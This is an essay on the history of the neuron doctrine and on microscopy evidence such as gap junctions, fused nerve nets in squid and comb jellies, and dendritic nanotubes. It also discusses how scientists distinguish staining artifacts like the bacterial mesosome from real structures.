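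Cajal had guessed in Stockholm that a granular cement might hold the two surfaces together, and the material in the cleft is similar. Its protein joins the two membranes from the outside without opening a passage between the cells, so the cells are contiguous rather than continuous, although a defender of the reticular theory might call the material a form of continuity.

### Golgi's stain in the electron microscope

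Unlike the black reaction, which shows a whole nerve cell but none of its membranes, an electron micrograph shows membranes in only a thin slice of the cell. A nerve cell body 20 micrometers across spans more than 300 sections, each 60 nanometers thick, and its branches may run for millimeters beyond them. A single section therefore shows hundreds of cut-off outlines and gives little idea of which cells they belong to.

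Peters writes in *Golgi, Cajal, and the Fine Structure of the Nervous System* that neuroanatomy was in decline by the mid-twentieth century, and that electron microscopists revived Golgi's methods in the 1970s to find out which cells the outlines in their images came from. The Norwegian anatomist Theodor Blackstad had already combined the two techniques in 1965. He damaged axons, stained the tissue by Golgi's method and used the electron microscope to look for degenerating endings on the blackened cells. His method combined Forel's use of degeneration with Golgi's stain, and the contact between the cells could now be seen.

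The silver chromate, however, is opaque to electrons and hides whatever it fills. In 1977 Fairén, Peters and Saldanha published a solution. They chose a black cell under the light microscope, replaced the silver deposit with fine gold particles and dissolved what remained of the deposit. The gold still marked the cell in every thin section, but left its contents and membrane visible.

To examine where two Golgi-stained cells meet, Golgi and Cajal needed the stain to blacken both, which it rarely did. A microscopist using an electron microscope needs only one black cell, because the other cell's membrane is visible even if it is unstained. The microscopist can also check directly for false endings by following the fiber through the next few sections after the deposit stops, to see whether the fiber stops there too or continues unstained.

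According to DeFelipe, the combined technique opened the way to reconstructing complex circuits from identified cells. It also helped with the old disputes. In their 1974 book on the cerebellum, Palay and Victoria Chan-Palay used both Golgi's stain and electron microscopy, and described the basket fibers that Golgi had depicted as running past the Purkinje cells into his network. The fibers form synapses on the Purkinje cell bodies, and each synapse has two membranes separated by a cleft.

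## Gap junctions and fused nerve nets

The synapses that Palay and Gray photographed in the 1950s had two membranes with a cleft between them. But the crayfish junction that Robertson examined in 1953 turned out to pass electric current directly from one cell to the other. Biologists have also found nerve cells that share a single membrane. Most of these exceptions occur in animals, or in parts of the cell, that Golgi left out of his network.

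### Channels between two membranes

In 1959 Edwin Furshpan and David Potter published experiments on a crayfish junction where a giant fiber in the nerve cord meets a motor fiber that helps flick the tail in an escape. They put fine electrodes inside both fibers, so they could pass current into either one and record the voltage in both. When an impulse reached the junction, the motor fiber responded after about a tenth of a millisecond. That left hardly any time for a chemical to carry the signal, since chemical synapses in squid and frogs take 0.5 to 4 milliseconds. Current passed into one fiber could also change the voltage in the other without any impulse.

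A positive change in voltage spread easily across the junction from the giant fiber to the motor fiber, but hardly at all in the other direction. Sherrington had explained one-way conduction by a membrane that lets something through in only one direction, and this junction fits his description more literally than a chemical synapse does. Most electrical synapses, however, conduct both ways.

Current can pass between neurons through a gap junction, a cluster of channels that joins the interiors of two cells while each keeps its own membrane. In vertebrates, each channel consists of two aligned rings of six protein molecules, one in each cell's membrane, with a pore through the middle. The two membranes are 2 to 4 nanometers apart, and the pore is 1.2 to 2 nanometers wide. It lets ions and small molecules through but blocks most proteins and anything larger.

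Early electron micrographs made the cell membranes at gap junctions look fused. A 3-nanometer gap disappears in a 60-nanometer section if the membranes tilt more than about 3 degrees, according to the tilt formula for thin sections. In 1967 Jean-Paul Revel and Morris Karnovsky soaked mouse heart and liver in a lanthanum solution, which filled the gap with metal and made it visible.

Scientific American's *Beyond the Neuron Doctrine* compares the channels to a short coupling between two hoses. Many nineteenth-century anatomists imagined similar tubing, but this coupling contains a very fine filter. The black reaction could not have revealed the coupling, because Špaček's silver chromate grains were about 10 nanometers across, several times the width of the pore. Two coupled cells would therefore still look separate on a Golgi slide.

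Coupling is also a matter of degree. If an experimenter passes a steady current into cell 1, the voltage changes in the two cells are related by

V₂ / V₁ = g(junction) / (g(junction) + g(membrane 2))

where g is conductance, the ease with which current flows. If current leaks out through the second cell's membrane nine times as easily as it crosses the junction, the second cell gets a tenth of the voltage change. Two cells can therefore influence each other all the time without acting as one. The coupling can change too. Conduction through some gap junctions depends on voltage, and a rise in calcium can close the channels, which keeps damage in one cell from spreading to the next.

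In the early 1970s physiologists found electrical coupling in the mammalian brainstem, and in 1999 two groups reported it between inhibitory cells in the rat cortex. Other researchers have found it in the hippocampus, retina, olfactory bulb and spinal cord, among other places. Chemical synapses are far more common.

Gap junctions are consistent with the doctrine's claim about structure, though the old choice between continuity and contiguity doesn't quite fit them. Salts and small molecules pass between the cells, but the membranes, nuclei and most proteins remain separate. Gap junctions are a bigger problem for the claim about function, because a strongly coupled group of cells may fire together. They also show the limits of Forel's evidence from degeneration, which could not rule out narrow bridges roughly like these between cells.

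Gap junctions partly support Golgi's view that contact between fibers was enough for an impulse to cross in any direction, since most of them conduct both ways. But in the mammalian cortex, the known junctions mostly join the dendrites or cell bodies of inhibitory cells, often of the same type. Golgi's network consisted of axon branches and was not selective about which cells it joined.

### One giant axon from many cells

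The squid has the best-known case of true fusion. In the 1930s the British zoologist J. Z. Young found that each of the giant axons running to the muscles of its mantle (the body wall) forms from the fused processes of hundreds of small nerve cells. These axons can be half a millimeter thick or more. Thick axons conduct faster than thin ones, and the squid needs speed because it escapes by contracting the mantle and shooting out a jet of water.

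The neuron doctrine is wrong about both the development and the structure of this squid fiber. Several cells join to form one axon and then share its cytoplasm. This gives little support to the chain theory of nerve growth, because the cells lie together in a ganglion and join the same axon in parallel, not end to end.

Axons do fuse here, as Golgi believed some did in the spinal cord. But the fusion joins hundreds of cells into a single giant axon that runs to a muscle, which is the opposite of a diffuse network. The giant axon also receives its signal from another giant fiber across an ordinary chemical synapse.

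### The nerve net of a comb jelly

Comb jellies, or ctenophores, are transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of cilia. They belong to one of the oldest branches of the animal kingdom and have a nerve net under the skin. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) reconstructed part of this net in a one-day-old *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, which at that age is small enough to freeze whole.

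They froze the animal under high pressure, as Korogod and colleagues did with mouse cortex, and embedded it in resin. In their microscope, a knife repeatedly shaves a thin layer off the block, and an electron beam scans each new surface. The images line up well because the block stays in place, so an anatomist can follow a thin fiber through the whole stack.

This stack contained five nerve-net cells. The team had already found that the branches of a single cell join one another. The branches of all five cells also formed one continuous network, with no chemical or electrical synapses between the cells. Smaller stacks from two other animals, taken beneath the comb rows and along the gut, gave the same result.

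The absence of synapses is meaningful because the method could detect them elsewhere. Burkhardt and colleagues found gap junctions in the comb plates of the same species, and chemical synapses from the net to the cells that carry the beating cilia. They also cite an earlier study that detected no gap-junction gene activity in the cell bodies of the net.

As a second test, they injected DiI, a dye that spreads within membranes, into one cell of a two-cell embryo. The dye mostly stayed in the half of the body that grew from that cell, but it appeared in nerve-net cells throughout the animal. A continuous membrane would produce this pattern, but cells that moved across the body during development could also have carried the dye. The result is therefore weaker evidence alone than together with the images.

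The fibers look like strings of beads, and some of the narrow stretches are just wide enough for microtubules, the stiff protein tubes inside a cell. The images show microtubules passing through these stretches, so they are not hidden boundaries between cells. Burkhardt and colleagues also found no difference between axons and dendrites in the net. Nobody knows how signals travel through it. Burkhardt's team suggests that the net may release chemical messengers from many points along its fibers, which would fit the slow conduction others have measured in comb jellies.

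This net contradicts the doctrine's claim about structure. It may also contradict the claim about development, depending on how the net forms, which is still unknown. If separate cells grow toward each other and fuse, the net develops much as Held thought vertebrate nerve cells did. If the cells divide without fully separating, they were never independent. Cajal regarded any real fusions as chance arrangements or deformities, but that description doesn't fit a network found in three animals.

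This nerve net supports Golgi on one point, because it has no boundaries inside it. But it also has no axons or dendrites, so it doesn't closely match his theory or Gerlach's, and its connections with other cells include ordinary synapses. It doesn't support Apáthy's claim either, because he traced his continuous fibrils in leeches and earthworms.

The animals in this study were very young, and adults might differ. *Revisiting nerve nets* (2026) cites later studies that describe a second fused net in comb jellies, near the sense organ at the end of the body opposite the mouth. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* (2023) describes another fused net, in the tentacle pocket of a different comb jelly. But it argues that fused nets are probably rare specializations that evolved later, and that chemical signaling predominates even in these animals. It also favors the view that comb jellies evolved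 nerve cells independently of other animals. If so, the first nerve cells in our own ancestry may never have formed a fused net.

A nerve net can also lack synapses and still consist of separate cells. *Revisiting nerve nets* describes an electron microscope study that found no synapses among 20 connected neurons in the inner net of *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. Gap junctions where the neurons' branches meet may link them electrically. This arrangement and the comb jelly's could look the same through a light microscope.

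### Thin tubes between dendrites

More recently, Chang, Krüssel and colleagues (2025) described thin bridges, which they call dendritic nanotubes, between the dendrites of different neurons in the mammalian brain (*Intercellular communication in the brain through a dendritic nanotubular network*, *Science*). According to *Snapshot on Cell-to-Cell Communication Nanotubes* (2026), these nanotubes are on average 3 micrometers long, are less than 400 nanometers wide and last a few hours.

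Chang and colleagues began with existing electron micrographs of mouse and human brain. In some of them, a filopodium, a thin protrusion from a dendrite, touched a neighboring dendrite, and the contact had none of the usual features of a chemical synapse. Most neuroscientists had treated filopodia only as early stages of synapses. The team then looked for these contacts in mouse cortex using super-resolution microscopy, which shows finer detail than ordinary light microscopy, and watched them form between living neurons in culture.

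They made several checks that the bridges were real and did something:

- A machine-learning program sorted dendritic outgrowths by shape and separated the nanotubes from synaptic spines.
- Calcium signals spread between connected neurons in culture, and the spread stopped when the experimenters blocked nanotube formation.
- When they injected amyloid-beta, a protein fragment that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, into one neuron in a slice of mouse brain, it reached neighboring neurons. Blocking the nanotubes stopped this too.

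The blocking experiments are the best of these checks, because a structure that existed only in the images could not carry anything. Their value depends on how specific the block was. The nanotubes contain actin, a protein that cells use for many other purposes, and Belian and Zurzolo (2026), in *Breaking cellular boundaries*, warn that the effects of disrupting its regulators are therefore hard to interpret. The shape test shows that the tubes are not spines, but Belian and Zurzolo point out that shape cannot distinguish a working nanotube from an ordinary filopodium. Biologists have no molecular marker for nanotubes that would distinguish the two.

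The electron micrographs may also show contacts that did not exist in life, because ordinary chemical fixation removes most of the fluid between cells and could press a passing filopodium against a dendrite. Observations of cultures partly address this objection, since the experimenters saw contacts form without fixing the cells, but cultured neurons have far more room around them than neurons in a brain.

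*Nanotubular networks in the aging brain* (Jategaonkar, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes nanotubes as closed at the end, with a membrane between the two cells. The name "nanotube" suggests an open pipe, as does the title of Johns Hopkins Medicine's press release, *Brain Cells Form 'Pneumatic Tubes' to Spread Toxic Molecules* (2025). Small molecules might still cross through gap junctions at the tip. These would be easy to miss because the images of human tissue are 33 nanometers apart, and in a section that thick, a 3-nanometer gap blurs if it is tilted by about 5 degrees.

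Amyloid-beta is harder to explain because a single molecule weighs about 4,500 daltons, and gap junctions generally stop anything much over 1,000. Jategaonkar and colleagues list three possibilities: the membranes may fuse briefly, the receiving cell may take in the protein at the point of contact, or the protein may slide along the outside of the tube. Only the first would join the two cells' interiors, and nobody has seen it happen at a dendritic nanotube. According to Belian and Zurzolo, researchers have seen proteins and mitochondria move through open tubes between living cells in zebrafish embryos, so such passages are possible in principle.

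Published responses have mostly been commentaries and reviews, which can't confirm the results the way another laboratory repeating the experiments could. In *Hidden networks in the brain*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Budinger and Heneka (2025) write that the discovery may reveal "a hidden layer of connectivity". Hyungbae Kwon, who led the work, eventually wants to create a nanotube artificially and see how it affects the cells. That would complement the blocking experiments, since a treatment that removes nanotubes probably changes other things too.

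So far, dendritic nanotubes don't contradict the doctrine's claims about structure or development. If the results hold up, they would weaken its claim about function, because neurons would be exchanging signals and proteins outside their synapses. Cajal had allowed for hidden filaments between neurons, and closed tubes would be easy to add to his account. They fit Golgi's account poorly, because it was Gerlach who proposed a net of joined dendrites.

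### How close this comes to Golgi's network

Burkhardt and colleagues write that Gerlach and Golgi both proposed that neurons are continuous. That is a fair summary for a paper about comb jellies, but Golgi's claim was about axon branches in vertebrates, and he did not insist that they fuse. A discovery would support his claim only if it involved so many vertebrate axons that most signals had to pass through the network they form. A fused net in an invertebrate therefore doesn't support it, and Golgi himself did not accept Apáthy's work on worms as support.

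The closest candidate for the network Golgi proposed comes from the dentate gyrus, his favorite example. In 2007 Hamzei-Sichani and colleagues reported about ten gap junctions between axons of its small nerve cells in rats, where the axons run through the neighboring part of the hippocampus. Current can probably pass either way through these junctions. But each axon keeps its own membrane, and the same axons also end in large chemical synapses on particular cells.

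Rare fusions could still escape notice in vertebrates. Programs that reconstruct neurons from electron micrographs often join two cells by mistake, so the people who check the results usually split any object with two cell bodies. They are nearly always right to do so, but they might also split a genuine fusion. Cajal's rule about crossings could have led to the same mistake. Such errors could hide an occasional fused pair, but hardly a network running through the whole gray matter.

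### Whether the doctrine needs revising

In *The Neuron Doctrine, Redux* (2005), Bullock, Bennett and colleagues take the doctrine to be that a neuron is a distinct unit in anatomy and function, and that it develops from one precursor cell. They grant that part of this has held up, but conclude that the doctrine "no longer encompasses important aspects of neuron function". Besides gap junctions, their evidence includes:

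- impulses that start in dendrites, and slow changes in voltage that never become impulses;
- transmitters that cells release away from synapses, and substances that alter how whole groups of neurons respond;
- signals between neurons and glia.

A defender of the doctrine can accept every item on this list and answer that the cell is still the unit. A dendrite where an impulse starts is still part of a cell. A gap junction connects two membranes, and a transmitter that drifts away from its synapse still acts on receptors in a particular cell's membrane. None of the evidence listed requires fused cells. This reply fits well with Guillery's view that the doctrine is mainly a practical way to break the nervous system into parts, because someone mapping a circuit can add electrical connections and still treat neurons as its parts.

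The reply works for structure but not for function. If a branch of a dendrite can process signals partly by itself, and a group of coupled cells can fire together, then the unit of signaling is sometimes smaller than a cell and sometimes larger. Calling the cell the unit anyway would turn a claim about how neurons work into a definition, which was Golgi's complaint about the word "neuron" in 1906. Bullock and colleagues are right that the doctrine's account of function needs revising, but that doesn't mean Golgi was right about the anatomy.

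The squid and the comb jelly contradict the neuron doctrine's structural claim if it covers every nerve cell in every animal. In 1907 Cajal offered to change sides if anyone showed him one clear, constant fact in favor of the network. Burkhardt and colleagues have probably found such a fact in comb jellies, but Cajal could reasonably have asked for another from a vertebrate before giving up his account of the brain.

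## How microscopists tell an artifact from a real structure

In 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He wrote that when people look at something obscure, each sees it in his own way. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter from 1983, thinks the ban was sensible, because the lenses of the day mostly showed their own defects. Even in the 1860s microscopists seriously debated whether the globules they saw in living matter were real or came from the instrument. (They came from the instrument.)

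Better lenses removed many of these artifacts, but stains and fixatives added new ones. The check philosophers discuss most is robustness, agreement among several methods whose possible errors are independent.

### Agreement between unrelated methods

Hacking's main example is the blood platelet, a cell fragment that helps blood to clot. An electron microscope shows small dark dots in platelets, called dense bodies. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the electron microscope produced them. He mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and took electron micrographs. He then treated the most striking specimens with a fluorescent stain and looked at the same squares under a light microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement, and within five minutes of examining the pictures Skaer knew he had been wrong.

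Electron microscopy, which passes electrons through a specimen, and fluorescence microscopy, which detects light from a dye, rely on almost entirely different physical processes. Hacking says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same pattern of dots when the platelet contained no such structures.

This argument works against an artifact of the microscope but not against damage done earlier. Both pictures came from the same slice, so if slicing had created the dots, both would show them. For dense bodies, separate evidence comes from the Cell Image Library's electron micrograph of a whole, unfixed platelet. The dots are visible in it because they contain calcium, which blocks electrons.

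The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes the general procedure in four steps:

1. Use several independent ways of detecting or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same in all the results.
3. Find out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any disagreement.

He also explains why agreement between methods is valuable. If m methods fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is pᵐ. For three methods that each fail four times in ten, this is 0.4³ = 0.064, or about one in sixteen. A conclusion with several independent supports is therefore more certain than its best support alone would make it. A long chain of reasoning, however, is less reliable than its weakest step, because every step must hold. Ten independent steps that are each 90 percent reliable all hold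 only about 35 percent of the time.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a method shows two nerve cells as separate with probability 0.9 when they are separate and 0.4 when they are fused. One observation of separate cells multiplies the odds that they are separate by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and three independent observations multiply the odds by 2.25³, or about 11.4. These probabilities are invented, but the odds would also rise with any other method that is more likely to show cells as separate when they are separate than when they are fused.

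Now suppose that the three methods usually succeed or fail together. Nine times in ten, whatever decides one report decides all three, and only the tenth time are they independent. The chance of getting three reports of "separate" is then

- 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.883 if the cells are separate
- 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4³ = 0.366 if they are fused

Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 2.4, hardly more than a single report gives. Adding a fourth method of the same kind, or many more, would not raise it.

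| Reports of "separate" | Odds multiplied by | Probability of separate cells, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.25 | 69% |
| Three, independent | 11.4 | 92% |
| Three, usually sharing their errors | 2.4 | 71% |

Wimsatt calls agreement of this last kind illusory robustness. His example comes from evolutionary biology, where nearly all of a dozen mathematical models implied that natural selection between whole groups of organisms should rarely matter. The agreement looked impressive because biologists on both sides of the issue had built the models. The biologist M. J. Wade then tested this with flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm selection between individuals. He went on to find five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weak. Every model included at least three of them, and five included all five.

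Whether two methods are independent depends on the error in question. If the error is a deposit that stops partway along a basket fiber, Cajal's three kinds of stain are close to independent, and their agreement is worth roughly the 11.4 in the table.

If a bridge between two nerve cells is too thin for a light microscope to resolve, each stain would show the cells as separate equally often with or without the bridge. Each result would then multiply the odds that the bridge exists by 1, so thirty stains would be no more informative than one.

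### Dendritic spines and a failed test

For several years, only Golgi's stain and the related, mercury-based Golgi-Cox stain showed dendritic spines. Both use potassium dichromate and leave a metal deposit, so they could easily have produced the same artifact. *The dendritic spine story* (DeFelipe, 2015) reports that Kölliker and Golgi regarded the spines as something like needle-shaped crystals of silver chromate on the cell surface.

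Methylene blue contains neither silver nor mercury, so it was a much better test of whether dendritic spines were artifacts of stains made with those metals. In 1895 the anatomist Meyer reported that he could not find the spines with it.

Cajal's first defense was that the spines were "constantly present at the same regions" of the dendrites, whatever the animal, and always missing from the cell body, the first stretch of the axon and the base of the thick dendrites. Crystals that settled at random on a stained cell should have settled on its body too. This is a good argument against random crystals, but a deposit might still form wherever the surface of a dendrite has some special chemistry.

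Cajal also repeated Meyer's test. Meyer's procedure stained the dendrites too faintly for anyone to see spines on them. Cajal changed the procedure, borrowing from Dogiel and Bethe, and in 1896 he reported that methylene blue did show the spines. Turner in 1900 and Soukhanoff and colleagues in 1904 also saw them with the dye.

A critic could complain that Cajal had adjusted the recipe until it produced the result he wanted. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this problem the experimenter's regress: scientists judge whether an experiment worked by whether it gave the right result, but they need the experiment to find out what the right result is. Cajal could avoid this problem because anyone can see that a dendrite is pale without having an opinion about spines. If Meyer's procedure would have missed real spines 95 times in 100, its failure to show them multiplied the odds against their existence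 by only about 1.05 (1 / 0.95).

Cajal later used a negative result to support his own view of dendritic spines. Held accepted that there was something on the dendrites but thought the spines were axon endings, badly stained and fused with the dendrite. Cajal answered that neurofibril stains color the finest axon endings, so they should have colored the spines if Held was right, but they never do. The missing stain was informative because Cajal knew that these stains could show axon endings.

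Bethe drew the spines much as Cajal did but took them for the starting points of a network between the cells. The agreement between the stains made it likely that spines existed but did not show what they were for. Their function was not shown until 1959, when Gray's electron micrographs revealed synapses on them. DeFelipe thinks the methylene blue results probably persuaded Golgi to include spines in his drawings of 1901.

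### The Golgi apparatus

Cajal could point out that the spines appeared consistently, but the net that Golgi found inside nerve cells did not stain consistently at first. According to *The Golgi Apparatus*, a review of its history and function, Emilio Veratti, working in Golgi's laboratory, found the same net in cells of the fourth cranial nerve. This encouraged Golgi to continue, and he eventually got reliable staining in the Purkinje cells of the barn owl.

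Veratti repeated Golgi's result with the same kind of stain, so he could not rule out an error caused by the stain. For half a century after Golgi's 1898 report, microscopists saw the apparatus only by treating cells with silver or osmium. Both methods are prone to artifacts, and *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* describes a field split into "believers" and "non-believers".

The skeptics had reason to doubt the stains, but inconsistent appearance alone is weak evidence that a structure is unreal. Wimsatt describes how engineers combined many satellite pictures of Mars to cancel out random noise. The planet became clearer, but its moon Deimos disappeared because it was never in the same place twice. The engineers knew that Deimos existed and could adjust the program to bring it back, but microscopists did not know whether the Golgi apparatus existed. If they accepted only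 what appeared consistently, they could likewise exclude a real structure that moved or took up a stain only in certain states of the cell.

Dalton and Felix published electron micrographs of the Golgi apparatus in the 1950s. It consists of flattened sacs surrounded by small tubes and vesicles (*Morpho-Functional Architecture of the Golgi Complex of Neuroendocrine Cells*). Microscopists then found similar stacks in plant cells, where they are scattered instead of lying near the nucleus (*The ER–Golgi intermediate compartment*). Electron microscopy confirmed that Golgi had found a real structure, but showed that it was made of stacked sacs, not the net of ribbon-like threads he had described.

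This confirmation was not fully independent, because ordinary electron micrographs also depend on osmium. An osmium artifact could in principle have appeared under both kinds of microscope. That was unlikely, since a clump of metal does not usually form a neat stack of sacs, and later evidence avoids the problem. Biologists can make living cells produce fluorescent proteins that light up the apparatus, then find the same structure in the same cell with an electron microscope. They have also followed newly made proteins with radioactive labels. *What is the Golgi apparatus, and why are we asking?* (Munro, 2011) explains that these studies led to the view that proteins pass through the apparatus on their way to the cell surface. The apparatus processes proteins before the cell is stained, so it cannot be an artifact of staining.

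### The bacterial mesosome

The mesosome is a bag of folded membrane that electron microscopists first saw inside gram-positive bacteria, a large group with thick cell walls. *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003) dates the supposed discovery to the 1950s and 1960s and its retraction to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Nobody knew what mesosomes did, but they often touched the bacterium's DNA in the thin sections Woutera van Iterson studied in Amsterdam, as her former student recalls in *The Bacterial Nucleoid*. This fit a popular model in which bacteria attach their DNA to the cell membrane to divide it between daughter cells.

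Her colleague Nanne Nanninga began to study the same species, *Bacillus subtilis*, in about 1967 by freeze-fracture, in which a microscopist freezes the cells, cracks them open and makes a metal replica of the exposed surface. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, Nanninga recalls that he found no mesosomes in cells he had only frozen, but that they appeared when he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide first. In 1971 he published only a mild warning that "some care is needed" with chemically fixed material. At conferences people reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility.

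Other microscopists then varied the chemical treatment and saw the mesosomes change. In 1981 Ebersold and colleagues called them "method dependent artifacts" in the title of a paper.

In 1993 Nicolas Rasmussen used the history of the mesosome to argue against robustness, the idea that agreement among different techniques is evidence that a structure is real. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) summarizes his argument. For fifteen years electron microscopists prepared bacteria by a variety of techniques and took the pictures as evidence for mesosomes, but they later decided that the techniques had produced the mesosomes. Agreement among techniques had therefore supported a false conclusion. Rasmussen also thought that the microscopists had fallen into the experimenter's regress, because they judged techniques by the results they gave.

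Culp replies in *Defending Robustness* that Rasmussen had not read enough of the research. She argues that the more robust body of data came to count against the mesosome being a real structure, and that microscopists rightly used robustness to reject it.

The possibility of shared error supports Culp on the early agreement. If osmium makes mesosomes, then techniques that all use osmium share a source of error even if they differ in every other step, and hundreds of their pictures are little better evidence than one. But this was much harder to see in 1965, when a microscopist could list many steps that the techniques shared and many that differed without knowing which ones mattered. Freezing did not immediately expose the problem either. In 1968 Nanninga himself and Charles Remsen each published papers on the structure of mesosomes in frozen and etched *Bacillus subtilis*. Rasmussen is right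 that scientists cannot learn which methods are independent from a rule to trust independent methods.

Robert Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects Culp's account and doubts that robustness matters much. He thinks microbiologists used what he calls reliable process reasoning, in which they decided which experimental process was reliable, gave reasons for that decision, and then accepted what the process showed.

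This fits Nanninga's experiment well. He kept the freezing and fracturing the same, added one step, and found that the added step made the difference. He did not rely on how many methods agreed. But the result did not show whether osmium created mesosomes or preserved real ones that freezing destroyed. To choose between these explanations, he needed a reason to trust freezing more than osmium.

Some of the reasons for trusting freezing come from cells never thought to contain mesosomes. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, a study of stacked membranes inside cells, lists several. In sea urchin eggs, glutaraldehyde produced large membrane bubbles where two membranes had begun to fuse. In a human cell line, aldehydes shrank small round compartments into irregular shapes with broad tubes sticking out. This evidence that chemical fixation distorts membranes avoids the regress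 because it doesn't depend on any assumption about bacteria.

They also bring Hudson's view closer to Culp's than he seems to want. The case for freezing depends on similar results from eggs, human cells and bacteria, which is agreement between separate sources of evidence. Hudson's account explains the decisive experiment better, but robustness helps to explain why anyone should believe its result.

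### Acting on the specimen

A microscopist can also manipulate a structure and see whether it responds. Hacking describes pushing a tiny glass needle into a cell under the microscope and injecting fluid into one part of it. If the needle meets that part where the image shows it, and the fluid goes in, the part is very unlikely to have been produced by the lens. Microscopists who do this regularly also learn which fringes and specks to ignore.

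Hacking thinks such practice matters more than theory. He cites the field emission microscope, which physicists used to make pictures of large molecules. They first believed the pictures were something like shadows and later decided that they came from diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves, but they trusted the same pictures throughout. This is a fair reply to the claim that every image depends on a theory of the instrument. It is less reassuring about artifacts, because people can also keep trusting a bad picture when the theory changes.

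The metal grids under Skaer's platelets offer another check, because their pattern is known in advance. Their makers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal in the pattern. Many kinds of microscope then show the pattern that was drawn. Hacking uses the grid to argue that microscopes can be trusted about things too small to see with the naked eye. The grid tests the microscope very well, but it hardly tests specimen preparation, because metal letters survive treatments that would ruin a cell.

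### Explaining how the artifact arises

If a structure appears only after one treatment, the evidence that it is an artifact is stronger when someone can explain how the treatment produces it. In the study of stacked membranes, chemical fixation always produced crumpled membranes and freezing under high pressure never did. The suggested cause is that the chemicals draw water out of the spaces between the membranes without shortening the membranes, which then have to fold.

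The effect could be large. A sphere that loses 30 percent of its volume needs about 21 percent less surface, since 0.7 to the power of 2/3 is about 0.79. If its membrane keeps its full area, about a fifth of that area is excess. The same process might fold a bacterium's membrane inward to make a mesosome, but this explanation still needs testing in bacteria.

An explanation of an artifact should also predict when it will become more or less common. If mesosomes form when a fixative disturbs the membrane, bacteria with damaged membranes might well have more of them. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports such a result. Under the electron microscope, *Bacillus subtilis* cells grown for twelve hours with diaphorin, a substance that harms them, had rough, damaged surfaces and often contained mesosome-like folds. A few were full of them. Cells grown for the same time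 without diaphorin had smooth surfaces and no conspicuous folds.

Microbiologists also often see these folds in bacteria treated with antibiotics. The folds are artifacts, but like the oval vesicles at inhibitory synapses, they can still be useful evidence, in this case that a drug has damaged the membrane.

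## Was the neuron doctrine justified before electron microscopy?

Most neuroanatomists accepted the neuron doctrine half a century before anyone could see the boundary between two nerve cells. DeFelipe writes that by the end of the nineteenth century it had more support than any other account of the nervous system. The electron micrographs of the 1950s showed that the anatomists had been mostly right about structure. But they could have been right by luck, so whether the doctrine was justified depends on how good their reasons were at the time.

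### The standard account

In the usual history, several lines of evidence came together around 1890. His had seen separate cells in embryos, Forel had seen damage stop at the edge of a cell, and Cajal then found the free endings and persuaded Kölliker. De Carlos and Borrell describe this as the fall of a ruling theory, since most anatomists had believed in Gerlach's network until then. Cajal liked this version too, and the magazine article *A Cold Day in Stockholm* (Distillations, 2023) quotes him calling his work "an act of rebellion".

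*Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* argues that the neuron doctrine did not overthrow an older paradigm, because it grew out of a "pre-paradigm state", in which a science has no shared framework yet. This account fits the 1880s better. Golgi had already refuted Gerlach's net of dendrites, and his own net of axons had few followers outside Italy. Anatomists who changed their minds in 1890 were giving up a guess about where thin fibers went, which may be why so many of them did so quickly.

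Jones adds that the doctrine also appealed to anatomists because it gave them a practical way to study the nervous system. The black reaction showed that nerve cells of one kind have the same shape wherever they occur, even in different species, so anatomists could name the kinds and work out how they connect. All 45 papers Cajal published between 1888 and 1891 have the word "connections" in the title or in the heading of a long subsection. Golgi's network gave anatomists very little to work on, because they couldn't trace a fiber to a particular destination once it entered the network. The doctrine's usefulness made it attractive but didn't show that it was true.

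### Who said it first

Bock objects that the usual history gives Cajal too much credit. He gives priority to Edward Schäfer, who in 1877 stained the nerve fibers of a jellyfish with gold chloride and reported that each was "entirely distinct" from every other. Gerlach had also used gold chloride when he saw his network, but in gray matter, where the fibers are much more crowded than in Schäfer's jellyfish. The choice of tissue may therefore have mattered more than the stain.

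In 1881 Armauer Hansen found that the motor nerves of leeches end on the muscles in triangular thickenings and do not rejoin one another. Three years later Retzius saw only free nerve endings in the inner ears of several kinds of vertebrate. Neither man was trying to refute the reticular theory, and Retzius did not mention it.

Hansen's pupil Fridtjof Nansen, later famous as a polar explorer, set out to refute the idea that nerve cells connect by fusing. He learned Golgi's stain, the black reaction, in Pavia in 1886 and published a monograph the next year. He argued that if nerve cells usually connected this way, fusions ought to be common. He had examined a great many preparations without finding one he could be sure of, and he concluded that direct fusions do not exist "as a rule". Jones writes that Nansen never published what he saw with Golgi's stain, but Bock quotes the monograph by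 page, so Jones must be mistaken.

Nansen's argument is better than it looks, and a little arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose that a fraction f of the contacts between cells are fusions, and that a microscopist who comes across a fusion recognizes it with probability d. The chance of finding none in n contacts is then

(1 − f × d)ⁿ

If an observer examines 100 contacts between neurons and recognizes only one in ten fusions, his chance of finding none is about 1 in 170 (0.95¹⁰⁰) when half of all contacts are fusions, and 99 percent when one in a thousand is. If the fusions are too thin for his microscope to show, he will never find any, however common they are. These figures are invented, but it was right to conclude that neurons are separate "as a rule".

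His had good evidence that nerve cells start out separate, and Forel had good evidence that they live and die separately. De Carlos and Borrell are therefore unfair to both when they say that His, Forel and Nansen suggested the individuality of the nerve cell but "had never demonstrated it". Cajal added a picture of how an axon ends in the gray matter, which His and Forel lacked. So priority depends on which of these claims is meant.

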